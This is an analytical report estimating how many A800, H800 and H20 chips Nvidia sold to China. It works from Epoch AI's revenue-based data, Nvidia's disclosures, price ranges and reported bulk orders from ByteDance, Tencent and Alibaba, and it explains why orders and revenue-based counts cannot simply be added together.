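| Chip | Low | High | Geometric mean |
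|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H800 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000 | $13,000 | $11,400 |

The geometric mean suits this estimate because the formula divides by the price. Suppose Nvidia made $1 billion from a chip that sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. The low price gives 100,000 chips and the high price gives 66,700. The geometric mean gives 81,600, which is 22% above the low count, and the high count is 22% above that. The ordinary average, $12,500, gives 80,000 chips, which is proportionally closer to the low count than to the high one. The two methods differ by only 2% here, far less than the uncertainty in the price range.

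Uncertainty about the price directly affects the chip count. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the 90% interval for the H20 in 2024 runs from about 23% below the central estimate to about 30% above it. The price range alone would produce an interval from 18% below to 22% above, so price probably accounts for most of the uncertainty.

A price error also doesn't average out over time. If Nvidia received 10% less per H20 than the analyst assumed, the count is too low in every quarter, and a five-quarter total is too low by the same percentage. Treating the quarterly errors as independent would make the total look more precise than it is.

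### The check on Hopper sales outside China

The revenue method can be compared with a count from Nvidia in one case. In October 2025, Jensen Huang announced a count of 4 million Hopper GPUs. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported from Nvidia's presentation that the accompanying revenue figure was $100 billion for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI had the inputs for its own estimate: compute revenue, Hopper's estimated share of it, and a price range for each year.

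| Hopper outside China | Chips | Revenue | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's statement | 4.0 million | $100 billion | $25,000 |
| Epoch AI's model | 4.3 million | About $126 billion | About $29,300 |

Epoch AI's revenue figure is 26% too high and its price is 17% too high. These errors mostly cancel, so the count is only about 8% too high, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. If Epoch AI had combined its revenue figure with Nvidia's price of $25,000, it would have got 5 million chips.

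Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's announcement, so comparing its estimate with that announcement is not an independent test. By then, the H100 prices in most of the reports it had collected were in the low to mid $20,000s. At $24,000, the same revenue would have meant 5.25 million chips, an overestimate of 31%. That is probably a better guide to the method's possible error when nobody has announced the number of chips sold.

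Nvidia's revenue and chip count are also imprecise, because both are round numbers. For the same revenue, 3.5 million chips would mean an average price of $28,600, and 4.5 million would mean $22,200. In *NVIDIA at GTC October*, a transcript of the speech, Huang first said the figures left out China and Asia, then said only that they left out China. If they also left out the rest of Asia, Epoch AI's model should have produced higher totals than Nvidia's, because it covers every country except China.

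The $100 billion may also include networking. Nvidia later clarified that its matching $500 billion forecast for newer chips included networking, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang misspoke about $500 billion revenue from Blackwell Rubin*. Networking made up 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2025. Removing the same share from the Hopper figure would leave $89 billion, or about $22,000 per chip. This would widen the gap with Epoch AI's revenue figure, which excludes networking.

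Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the gap besides rounding, including server parts, software and sales of the lower-grade L40. None of these obviously amounts to $26 billion. For instance, Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that L40 sales came close to $20 billion, when one analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

For China, the price should match what the revenue figure covers. An estimate that takes a share of Nvidia's compute revenue includes some of these extras, so a higher price such as Epoch AI's $29,600 for the H800 may give a better count, even if Nvidia charged less for the chip. But Nvidia reported the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter for H20 products alone, so the price used there should be close to what Nvidia charged for an H20, which by 2025 was probably $10,000 to $12,000.

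## Working out the number of A800, H800 and H20 chips sold to April 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly data, generated in January 2026, add up to about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.495 million H20s. ChinaTalk used the same totals for what China bought legally. The H20 total includes about 58,000 chips that Nvidia sold after the April 2025 licence requirement, apparently to a customer outside China. Subtracting them corrects the total to about 1.44 million.

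Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 side by side for most of 2023, so an analyst has to divide one pool of revenue between two chips, one of which cost more than twice as much as the other. The H20's sales period did not overlap with theirs, so its count depends only on its own revenue and price.

### The A800 and H800, quarter by quarter

For each fiscal quarter, Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% of Nvidia's compute revenue for software and cloud services and divides the rest among the chips. It then uses its price ranges to convert each chip's revenue into units and spreads those units over calendar quarters.

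The published table shows only the calendar quarters, but the even daily rate makes it possible to work backwards. The first fiscal quarter with A800 sales began on 31 October 2022. The table has 28,117 A800s for the last calendar quarter of 2022, which therefore cover 62 days, at about 454 chips a day. Over the full 91-day fiscal quarter that makes about 41,300 chips. Some 13,200 of them fall in January 2023, and the rest of the 29,250 A800s listed for January to March belong to the next fiscal quarter. Repeating this for each quarter gives:

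| Fiscal quarter ended | A800s | H800s | Implied revenue | H800 share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2023 | 41,300 | 0 | $0.50 billion | 0% |
| 30 April 2023 | 24,000 | 11,000 | $0.62 billion | 53% |
| 30 July 2023 | 27,300 | 42,700 | $1.60 billion | 79% |
| 29 October 2023 | 28,500 | 62,700 | $2.20 billion | 84% |
| Total | 121,100 | 116,400 | $4.92 billion | 70% |

The revenue column shows the counts multiplied by Epoch AI's central prices of $12,200 and $29,600. A800 sales hardly change after the first quarter, and almost all the growth in 2023 comes from the H800.

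This split is based mostly on what Nvidia told investors about its worldwide business. Nvidia said that H100 revenue was already much higher than A100 revenue by January 2023, and that the A100 was in decline by September 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers made the same switch more slowly. For July to September 2023, it puts the H100 at 83% of combined H100 and A100 units, but the H800 at only 67% of combined H800 and A800 units. That may well be right, but Nvidia never published a figure for either China-specific chip that could confirm it.

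### How the split changes the count

At round prices of $12,000 for the A800 and $30,000 for the H800, the count is:

**units = $4.9 billion × (A800 share ÷ $12,000 + H800 share ÷ $30,000)**

| A800 share of revenue | A800s | H800s | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 163,000 | 163,000 | 163,000 |
| 15% | 61,000 | 139,000 | 200,000 | 158,000 |
| 30% (close to Epoch AI's) | 122,000 | 114,000 | 237,000 | 153,000 |
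| 50% | 204,000 | 82,000 | 286,000 | 146,000 |
| 100% | 408,000 | 0 | 408,000 | 129,000 |

The same revenue represents two and a half times as many chips if it all came from the A800 as it does if it all came from the H800. Each tenth of the revenue moved from the H800 to the A800 adds 24,500 chips. Prices matter less than this split. With 30% of revenue from the A800, the total is 284,000 chips if both prices are at the bottom of their ranges and 196,000 if both are at the top.

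Nvidia sold both chips, so neither extreme happened. But its accounts are consistent with a split of either 15% or 50%, and those two splits alone produce a range about as wide as the one from prices.

The estimate of total computing power barely depends on how revenue is split between A800s and H800s. An A800 has about 32% of an H100's arithmetic speed and cost about 40% as much as an H800, so a dollar bought a broadly similar amount of computing power either way. A poor split is therefore good enough for estimating H100-equivalents, but not for counting chips, for example to compare the number with a bulk order.

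Epoch AI's error ranges don't cover a very different split of revenue between the A800 and H800. Adding up the low ends of its quarterly 90% intervals, and then the high ends, gives 93,000 to 158,000 A800s and 94,000 to 144,000 H800s. Adding them this way is reasonable because a wrong price would shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction. An even split would give 204,000 A800s and 82,000 H800s, both outside these ranges.

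The A800 share may be too low. Four large Chinese companies reportedly ordered about 100,000 A800s in 2023, more than the 93,000 that Epoch AI counts for the whole year. Some of those orders may have fallen through or been due for delivery after the ban, but other customers were also buying A800s.

The $4.9 billion may also be too low. About $4.4 billion of it falls in fiscal 2024, below the $5 billion to $8 billion suggested by the methods based on China revenue. This is partly because some of those estimates include the months after the October 2023 ban, while Epoch AI's stops at the ban. If the true figure was $5 billion and the mix of chips was the same, Nvidia sold about 222,000 A800s and H800s in fiscal 2024, compared with 196,000 in Epoch AI's data. A figure of $8 billion would mean 355,000, which is hard to believe because the chips were on sale for only three of the four quarters.

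The server quotes support an H800 price near $25,000, which would also raise the count. Epoch AI's combined total of 237,500 therefore looks more likely to be too low than too high.

### The H20 in two steps

For the H20, the whole estimate fits in a few lines. It starts from the 13% of fiscal 2025 compute revenue that Epoch AI gives the chip:

- $102.3 billion × 0.13 ≈ $13.3 billion
- $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

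The next quarter uses Nvidia's own H20 revenue figure:

- $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips

The sum is 1.494 million, which is within about 0.1% of Epoch AI's total of 1,495,352. Such close agreement from rounded inputs should arouse suspicion, and it turns out to be partly a coincidence. Working backwards from the calendar quarters, as with the A800, gives these counts:

| Fiscal quarter ended | H20s in Epoch AI's data | Growth | Implied revenue |
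|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | 201,000 | – | $2.45 billion |
| 28 July 2024 | 234,000 | 16% | $2.85 billion |
| 27 October 2024 | 288,000 | 23% | $3.51 billion |
| 26 January 2025 | 336,000 | 17% | $4.10 billion |
| 27 April 2025 | 379,000 | 13% | $4.32 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | 58,000 | – | $0.66 billion |

The first five quarters total 1.44 million chips, 56,000 fewer than in the two-step calculation. The deduction for software and cloud services explains a little over half of the gap. Deducting 3%, the middle of the 1% to 5% range, from the $13.3 billion lowers the fiscal 2025 count from 1.09 million to 1.06 million, the same as in the table.

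The remainder comes from the April 2025 quarter, where Epoch AI seems to have applied its 13% share again instead of using Nvidia's own revenue figure of $4.6 billion. Thirteen per cent of about $34 billion in compute revenue, less 3%, is $4.3 billion, or about 376,000 chips. Nvidia's figure is better evidence, so 404,000 is the better count for that quarter. Adding Epoch AI's fiscal 2025 count gives a total of 1.46 million.

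The last row of the table, 58,000 H20s, accounts for the difference. At $11,400 each, these chips come to $660 million, so they are almost certainly the $650 million of chips that NVIDIA (2025) reported selling to a customer outside China. They belong in Epoch AI's data, which cover Nvidia's sales worldwide, but not in a count of sales to China. ChinaTalk treated the full total as China's purchases up to April 2025, and so overstated them by about 4%.

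Epoch AI calculates the cost column in its table by multiplying its quarterly unit counts by $12,000 for each A800 or H20 and $30,000 for each H800. Dividing the costs by those prices returns the same counts, so the column can't serve as a check on them.

### Was 13% right from the start?

Epoch AI's estimate for the H20's first quarter looks too high. Its 201,000 chips would have brought in about $2.45 billion, but Nvidia's China revenue from all products that quarter was only $2.5 billion by billing location, according to the Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. That would leave almost nothing for gaming cards and other products. Counting revenue by headquarters location leaves more room, with Epoch AI's H20 sales making up 58% of China revenue in the first half of fiscal 2025. That share is still higher than the 48% in April 2025, when H20 sales were much larger.

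In May 2024 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that data centre revenue in China was "down significantly" from its level before the October 2023 restrictions. But in Epoch AI's data, revenue from China-specific chips rose from $2.2 billion in the quarter ending October 2023 to $2.45 billion in the quarter ending April 2024. At least one of those figures must be wrong, unless Chinese spending on other data centre products collapsed. An underestimate of A800 and H800 revenue or an overestimate of H20 revenue would help to explain the contradiction.

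If the H20 brought in half of $2.2 billion in its first quarter, Nvidia sold about 90,000 of the chips in that quarter, 110,000 fewer than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's total for the year could still be right. If the H20 averaged 13% of compute revenue across fiscal 2025, Nvidia sold the missing chips later in the year, and only the timing is wrong. If the H20's share was well below 13% in the spring and never rose above 13%, the total is too high by roughly 110,000.

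### Changing the price and the revenue share

| What changes | H20s sold to 27 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (13%; $12,200, then $11,400) | 1.49 million |
| Price of $10,000 throughout | 1.79 million |
| Price of $15,000, then $13,000 | 1.24 million |
| Revenue share of 9% in fiscal 2025 | 1.16 million |
| Revenue share of 11% in fiscal 2025 | 1.33 million |
| Revenue share of 15% in fiscal 2025 | 1.66 million |

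Each row changes one input and holds the other fixed. The revenue share applies only to fiscal 2025, where each percentage point corresponds to about 84,000 chips. A price error affects both periods.

Shares of 9% and 13% correspond to about $9 billion and $13 billion of H20 revenue, the ends of the range that passed the tests on Nvidia's China figures. The table includes a 15% row because Epoch AI gives "around 15%" as a rounded average for all China-specific chips, and a reader could easily apply it to the H20 alone. Doing so would imply more than $15 billion of H20 sales in fiscal 2025, which is above every credible estimate.

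Setting both price and revenue to their extremes gives a total between 0.96 million and 1.8 million chips, but most reported prices fall in a narrower range. The total is about 1.1 million to 1.6 million if chips sold for $12,000 to $13,000 in fiscal 2025 and $10,000 to $12,000 in the following quarter, and fiscal 2025 revenue was $9.1 billion to $13.4 billion. Epoch AI's corrected total of 1.44 million is in the upper half of this range because its revenue share is close to the top of the plausible range. H20s sold through Taiwanese server makers could justify the higher share.

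Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales*, the page that accompanies the data, that most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. It leaves its figures unrounded because this makes sums slightly more accurate. So 1,495,352 is an estimate, though it looks like an exact count when another publication copies it.

In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its unit counts too low. Fixing the bug raised the counts, but for the H100 and H200 the price increases that followed Huang's announcement almost cancelled this out. The changelog doesn't give the net effect on the H20, so an H20 count copied from Epoch AI before January 2026 may not match the current one.

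### How a forecast became a count of 2024 shipments

The best-known figure for H20 sales is one million chips in 2024, worth $12 billion. It dates from early July 2024, when the Financial Times reported analyst forecasts that Nvidia would deliver more than one million H20s "over the coming months". Nvidia had then been selling the H20 for about five months. *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion* (Qian, 2024) attributed the forecast to SemiAnalysis the next day, and *Nvidia is reportedly making another China-focused AI chip* (Lim, 2024) did the same later that month.

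It is not very clear which months the forecast covered. Futu News, a service for retail investors, wrote in one part of its article that the million chips would ship in the second half of 2024 and in another that they would ship over the whole year. Epoch AI's data contain 963,000 H20s for calendar 2024, so by that measure a full-year forecast would have been nearly right. Only 600,000 of those fall in the second half, so a forecast for those six months would have been two thirds too high.

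In *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*, a summary of the Financial Times article, Tom's Hardware also obscured the source of the forecast by writing that "the company expects to ship" more than a million H20s. That reads as if Nvidia had given the number, but Nvidia had declined to comment on the forecasts.

By early 2025, news reports were describing the number as chips already shipped. Fortune (2025), relaying a Reuters report in February, wrote that analysts estimated Nvidia had shipped about one million H20s in 2024. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* repeated the estimate in March, along with revenue of more than $12 billion. Neither named the analysts. eWEEK, also drawing on Reuters, wrote that Nvidia "sold around 1 million H20 chips in 2024" without attributing the figure to analysts.

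Reuters most likely repeated the July forecast after the period it covered had ended, and other outlets then copied Reuters. The later reports give exactly the same numbers as in July, "more than one million" and "$12 billion", and don't describe any new work. The analysts may still have checked their forecast after the end of the year.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that roughly one million Nvidia GPUs were legally delivered to China in 2024, and describes most of them as H800s and H20s. The US government blocked H800 exports in October 2023, so a legal total for 2024 can't include them. The figure is probably the H20 forecast with the wrong label, so adding a separate H20 count to it would count the same chips twice.

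### Evidence that the forecast was about right

The forecast's $12 billion in revenue is consistent with Nvidia's later accounts. It would be 48% of fiscal 2025 China revenue by customer headquarters, the same share that the H20 had in the April 2025 quarter, and it falls within the $9 billion to $13 billion range. At $12,000 to $13,000 per chip, that range implies 0.7 million to 1.1 million H20s for the fiscal year.

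Sales in the April 2025 quarter also make a total near one million more plausible. Nvidia sold about 400,000 H20s that quarter, even though the licence requirement cut sales short. Given that rate, it could have sold 800,000 to one million over the preceding year, while sales were still growing.

Epoch AI's count of 963,000 chips for calendar 2024 is only partly independent confirmation. The revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, but the price is less independent. Epoch AI cited both the Reuters estimate of a million chips and a $12,000 price from TechPowerUp when it chose a price, and TechPowerUp was reporting on SemiAnalysis's forecast. If SemiAnalysis had the price wrong, the same mistake could be in both counts.

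There is some reason to doubt the H20 forecast, because SemiAnalysis later lowered its estimate for another chip in the same article. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 Ascend 910B chips over the same period. When Epoch AI later collected estimates of Huawei's 2024 volumes, SemiAnalysis's figure was 450,000, or 18% less. An error of the same size would reduce a million H20s to about 820,000. The H20 forecast may have held up better, though, because Huawei was struggling to manufacture its chips and Nvidia wasn't.

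The later evidence supports a figure between 800,000 and 1.1 million H20s for 2024, but it doesn't show that anyone arrived at one million by counting shipments.

### Other estimates for the period

A count based on customers gives a much lower number. According to heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*, a study published at the end of 2024 ranked ByteDance and Tencent behind only Microsoft as buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, but put the Chinese companies' total purchases at less than half a million chips.

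Half a million H20s at $12,200 each would have brought Nvidia $6.1 billion, a third less than the lowest credible revenue estimate for fiscal 2025. The study probably missed smaller buyers, so its total is more useful as a minimum than as an alternative to the revenue-based estimate. Reuters noted that H3C, Inspur, Lenovo and xFusion build servers with Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, and adding up the purchases of a few internet giants would miss most of what these server makers sell to other customers.

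SemiAnalysis offers clients a more direct rival to Epoch AI's data, a model that gives quarterly shipments and average prices for each chip and lists the A800, H800 and H20 separately. Its figures would be especially useful for checking the split between the A800 and H800, but the July 2024 forecast is the only one of its H20 numbers to have circulated widely in the press.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* reported in December 2024 that the analyst Claus Aasholm estimated H20 sales were growing 50% per quarter, much faster than the 16% to 23% in Epoch AI's data for that year. The article also concluded from his figures that Nvidia was earning "tens of billions of dollars" from the chip. That can't be right for 2024, since Nvidia's China revenue from all products was $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025.

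The growth rate is more plausible, and Nvidia's disclosures provide a way to turn it into a count. Adding the $2.5 billion of H20s it couldn't ship in the April 2025 quarter to the $4.6 billion it sold gives $7.1 billion. Dividing by 1.5 for each earlier quarter gives:

| Fiscal quarter ended | H20 revenue at 50% growth | H20s at $12,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | $1.40 billion | 115,000 |
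| 28 July 2024 | $2.10 billion | 172,000 |
| 27 October 2024 | $3.16 billion | 259,000 |
| 26 January 2025 | $4.73 billion | 388,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | $11.4 billion | 934,000 |

This path fits Kress's remark about weak Chinese sales in early 2024 better than a constant 13% does, and it implies revenue for the year close to the middle of the plausible range. Adding the 404,000 H20s from the April 2025 quarter brings the total to 1.34 million, about 100,000 below Epoch AI's corrected figure.

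This estimate depends heavily on one analyst's growth rate and on that rate continuing into 2025. Chinese companies rushed to order H20s early that year after the success of DeepSeek's AI models. If sales grew faster than 50% in that last quarter, sales in the earlier quarters were smaller than those in the table. For example, if sales grew 80% in the last quarter and 50% in each quarter before it, Nvidia would have sold about 780,000 H20s in fiscal 2025, and the total would be 1.18 million.

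## Using reported orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

Press reports of bulk orders look like a shortcut past all this estimation, because they sometimes give the number of chips. Most of them concern three companies: ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat; and Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group. But Nvidia has often delivered only a small part of what these customers reportedly ordered. Leaving aside the H200, the main reports are:

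| Reported | Buyers | Chips | Value | Delivery due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba | About 100,000 A800s | $1 billion | 2023 | Probably shipped |
| August 2023 | The same four | Includes almost 70,000 A800s for ByteDance | $4 billion | 2024 | October 2023 ban stopped most or all of it |
| April 2025 | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others | H20 | At least $16 billion | As soon as possible | At most about $4.6 billion shipped |
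| October 2026 | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | More than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s | Over $35 billion | From early 2027 | Nvidia expected to fill 5% to 10% |

### The $5 billion of orders from August 2023

Besides the $1 billion order that included about 100,000 A800s, the Financial Times reported that the four companies planned to spend $4 billion on chips for 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. ByteDance's almost 70,000 A800s for 2024 were worth about $700 million, or $10,000 each. The 2023 chips had the same unit price, but both prices come from one newspaper report and may rest on one source.

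If ByteDance's A800s were part of the $4 billion, $3.3 billion remains, enough for 330,000 A800s at $10,000 each or 132,000 H800s at $25,000 each.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the amounts. It replied that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead, according to *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023).

The October 2023 export rule came between the two delivery periods. Nvidia had reportedly completed its 2023 orders by then, so the 100,000 A800s probably shipped. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the orders for 2024 at more than $5 billion, and Nvidia had only six days to deliver any of them early. Any chips it shipped in time are already in its revenue for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, and it could not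 send the rest to China without a licence.

If the whole $5 billion of orders reported in August had been for A800s at $10,000 each, it would have bought 500,000 chips. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all the A800s and H800s Nvidia ever sold.

### The $16 billion of H20 orders from early 2025

The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. That was nearly as much as Nvidia's sales of all products in China over its previous fiscal year, which were $17 billion by billing location. The Information warned that Nvidia would benefit from the orders only if it could deliver them before a ban.

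After the ban, Nikkei Asia gave a second account in an article republished by KrASIA. It reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, ideally by the end of May. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the government stopped exports. This agrees with Nvidia's own figure of $4.6 billion for H20 sales in the quarter.

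The $12 billion and $16 billion figures largely cover the same orders. Nikkei's figure covers three companies, and The Information's also includes others, which could explain the difference.

### The RTX Pro 5500 orders from October 2026

Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports orders for more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. The card is made for powerful desktop workstations, but it complies with the export rules and is among the strongest Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy.

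None of these cards belongs in a count that ends in November 2026. Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Nvidia planned to supply samples in December and start commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027.

Even then, most of the orders will go unfilled. Reuters' sources said total Chinese orders exceeded six million cards, while Nvidia had indicated it could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they requested. For the three large companies, that would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

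Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the amount had risen from $35 billion to $70 billion, at $11,000 per card. That is about 6.4 million cards, close to the all-China total that Reuters had already reported. Most of the apparent rise therefore comes from counting every Chinese customer instead of three. The two totals are easy to confuse from headlines such as Stan's (2026) *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, which attributes the three companies' total to China as a whole.

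Bloomberg's sources expected only tens of thousands of cards, or about 1% of the orders, over the next few months. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) also gave 1% as the share Chinese AI labs expected. The 5% to 10% in Reuters' report may cover a longer period, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

### How to turn an order into units

An order's value needs four adjustments before it can say anything about chips sold:

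1. **Find the price basis.** The value may refer to single chips or whole servers, and to Nvidia's price or a distributor's.
2. **Remove servers and networking.** If the order includes them, subtract their cost before dividing by the chip's selling price.
3. **Assign delivery dates.** Split the chips among the quarters in which the customer was due to receive them.
4. **Subtract what never arrived.** This covers cancellations, bans and chips that Nvidia could not make in time.

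As a formula:

**units delivered = (order value − servers and networking) ÷ selling price × share due in the period × share of those delivered**

The assumed price per chip alone can cause a large error. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs* (2023) converted $1 billion of orders into about 100,000 A100s and H800s at an average of $10,000 each. That price is reasonable for an A100 but far too low for an H800. If ByteDance spent half the money on A100s at $10,000 and half on H800s at $25,000, it would have got 50,000 A100s and 20,000 H800s, 30% fewer chips in total.

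The Information's wording suggests that the $16 billion of H20 orders was for chips. Reuters (2025) gave an H20 price of $10,000 to $12,000, which implies 1.33 million to 1.6 million chips. The central price of $11,400 used earlier gives 1.40 million.

If the $16 billion was instead the price of complete servers, the orders were for only 656,000 H20s, at the early 2024 server price of about $24,400 per chip. Nikkei's figures support the higher count, because one million chips for a little over $12 billion is about $12,000 each, which is the price of a chip rather than its share of a server. Some of the money may still have been for networking. Subtracting 11%, networking's share of Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue in fiscal 2025, would lower the higher count from 1.40 million chips to 1.25 million.

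The delivery dates have to come from Nvidia's accounts. The H20s that it sold in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and those that it was unable to ship came to $7.1 billion, so about that much was due by then. With no deduction for networking, the conversion looks like this:

| | Value | H20s at $11,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reported | $16.0 billion | 1,404,000 |
| Due after 27 April, or never scheduled | −$8.9 billion | −781,000 |
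| Due by 27 April but not shipped | −$2.5 billion | −219,000 |
| Sold in the quarter | $4.6 billion | 404,000 |

At most about 29% of the reported orders turned into sales. The true share is probably lower, because some of the H20s sold that quarter must have come from orders placed in 2024.

The accounts for this one quarter don't settle which price basis is right. At $11,400 each, the 656,000 chips from the server calculation would be worth $7.5 billion to Nvidia, close to the $7.1 billion due. On that reading, Nvidia had scheduled nearly the whole order for delivery by the end of April. The main reason to prefer the other reading is Nikkei's report of a million chips.

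An analyst working only from press reports would have overestimated H20 sales. If Nvidia had delivered the $16 billion of chips at an even pace from 27 January, when its quarter began, to the end of May, when customers wanted them, about 58%, or roughly 810,000 H20s, would have shipped before the licence requirement on 9 April. That is twice what Nvidia actually sold to all its customers in the quarter.

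### Omdia's estimates for ByteDance and Tencent

Research firms also estimate how many chips each large customer bought. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reported an estimate from one such firm, Omdia, that ByteDance and Tencent had each bought roughly 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, behind Microsoft's 485,000 and just ahead of Meta's 224,000. Nvidia declined to comment. TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* reported that the Chinese figures include the H20, and called them orders, whereas Confino called them purchases.

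ByteDance's and Tencent's chips add up to 460,000. This sum is probably the source of heise online's figure of less than half a million for Chinese companies' total purchases. If so, that figure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of 963,000 H20s for 2024, because it leaves out Alibaba, Baidu and every smaller buyer.

Estimates like these can start from server shipments. Omdia's *Server Workload Tracker* covers shipments and capital spending by end user, as well as server configurations. An analyst can assign each server maker's shipments to the companies that will use them, then multiply the number of servers by the chips in each. For example, 28,750 eight-chip servers would hold 230,000 chips. A company's capital spending sets a rough ceiling on what it could have bought.

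The analyst has to avoid counting one server under both the factory that built it and the brand that sold it. According to EMSNow's *Omdia projects Foxconn to become the world’s largest server vendor*, Omdia credits contract manufacturers such as Foxconn with revenue only from the servers they sell directly to users, not those they build for brands such as Dell.

Epoch AI estimates each big American buyer's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, allocates chips in proportion, and compares the implied cost with the buyer's capital spending. For example, holding Meta's share at 11% implied that Nvidia products were becoming a smaller part of Meta's spending in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns the China-specific chips to Chinese customers as a group and does not estimate shares for individual Chinese companies.

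Omdia's numbers may be too low. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 chip sales was well below Epoch's own, possibly because Omdia's covered only part of the year. Meta also said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted. Meta never confirmed that it bought that many. If it did, and if Omdia missed the same proportion of the Chinese purchases, ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 350,000 chips.

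But some of the 230,000 may not belong in a China count, because a total for Hopper chips can include H100s that ByteDance bought for data centres outside China, where it could buy them legally. Omdia's figures are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the two companies' H20 purchases.

### Why orders can't be added to revenue-based counts

Adding reported orders to a count based on revenue overstates sales, because the count already includes the chips that were delivered and shouldn't include any that weren't. Adding the 1.40 million H20s on order to Epoch AI's corrected total of 1.44 million would give 2.84 million, which counts about 400,000 chips twice and includes a million that Nvidia never delivered.

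An order is still useful for checking other figures, such as the A800's price and Epoch AI's count of A800s, which were both checked against the 2023 order.

Adding orders to each other can also count the same chips twice, because ByteDance often gets its chips through a server maker. Suppose ByteDance orders 1,000 eight-chip servers, and the server maker orders 8,000 H20s from Nvidia to build them. If journalists report both orders, an analyst who adds them gets 16,000 chips. The same applies to smaller customers. Fortune reported in early 2025 that Chinese healthcare and education companies were adopting AI servers to run DeepSeek's models, and the chips in those servers would also be in the server makers' orders.

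Customers can also sell chips to each other. Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, relayed a report by the Chinese business outlet Caijing that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips and that Tencent and Alibaba had bought some of them. ByteDance reportedly denied it. If the report is true, adding up the three companies' purchases would count the resold chips twice.

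The size of the stockpile is also hard to believe at Nvidia's prices. Even if ByteDance had bought every H20 sold in the April 2025 quarter, on top of Omdia's 230,000 for 2024, it would have spent only about $7.4 billion. Caijing's figure of 100 billion yuan makes more sense as spending on whole servers. At 1.4 million yuan per eight-chip server, it would buy about 570,000 chips, though ByteDance would still have needed to buy most of the H20s sold in early 2025. Caijing's figure may also include orders that Nvidia never filled.

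Repeated news stories are a simpler source of error. Reuters' *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* took its figure from The Information, so the two articles are one piece of evidence. The 2023 ByteDance report is harder to interpret because it gave $1 billion and 100,000 chips for ByteDance alone, while the Financial Times gave the same amounts for four companies together. They can't both be complete accounts of what these companies ordered for 2023, and adding them would probably count many of ByteDance's chips twice.

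### Plans and requests reported as purchases

Journalists use "order" for anything from a signed contract to a purchase the customer only hopes to make. A headline figure may combine firm commitments with options, which let a customer buy more chips later but don't oblige it to. In the 2023 case, Data Center Dynamics wrote that the four companies had "ordered" $5 billion of chips and also that they "plan to spend" the money.

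In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. According to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), several companies had previously indicated that they would order tens of thousands. Counting those indications as purchases would have included chips that the companies had not yet ordered and that the regulator then told them not to buy.

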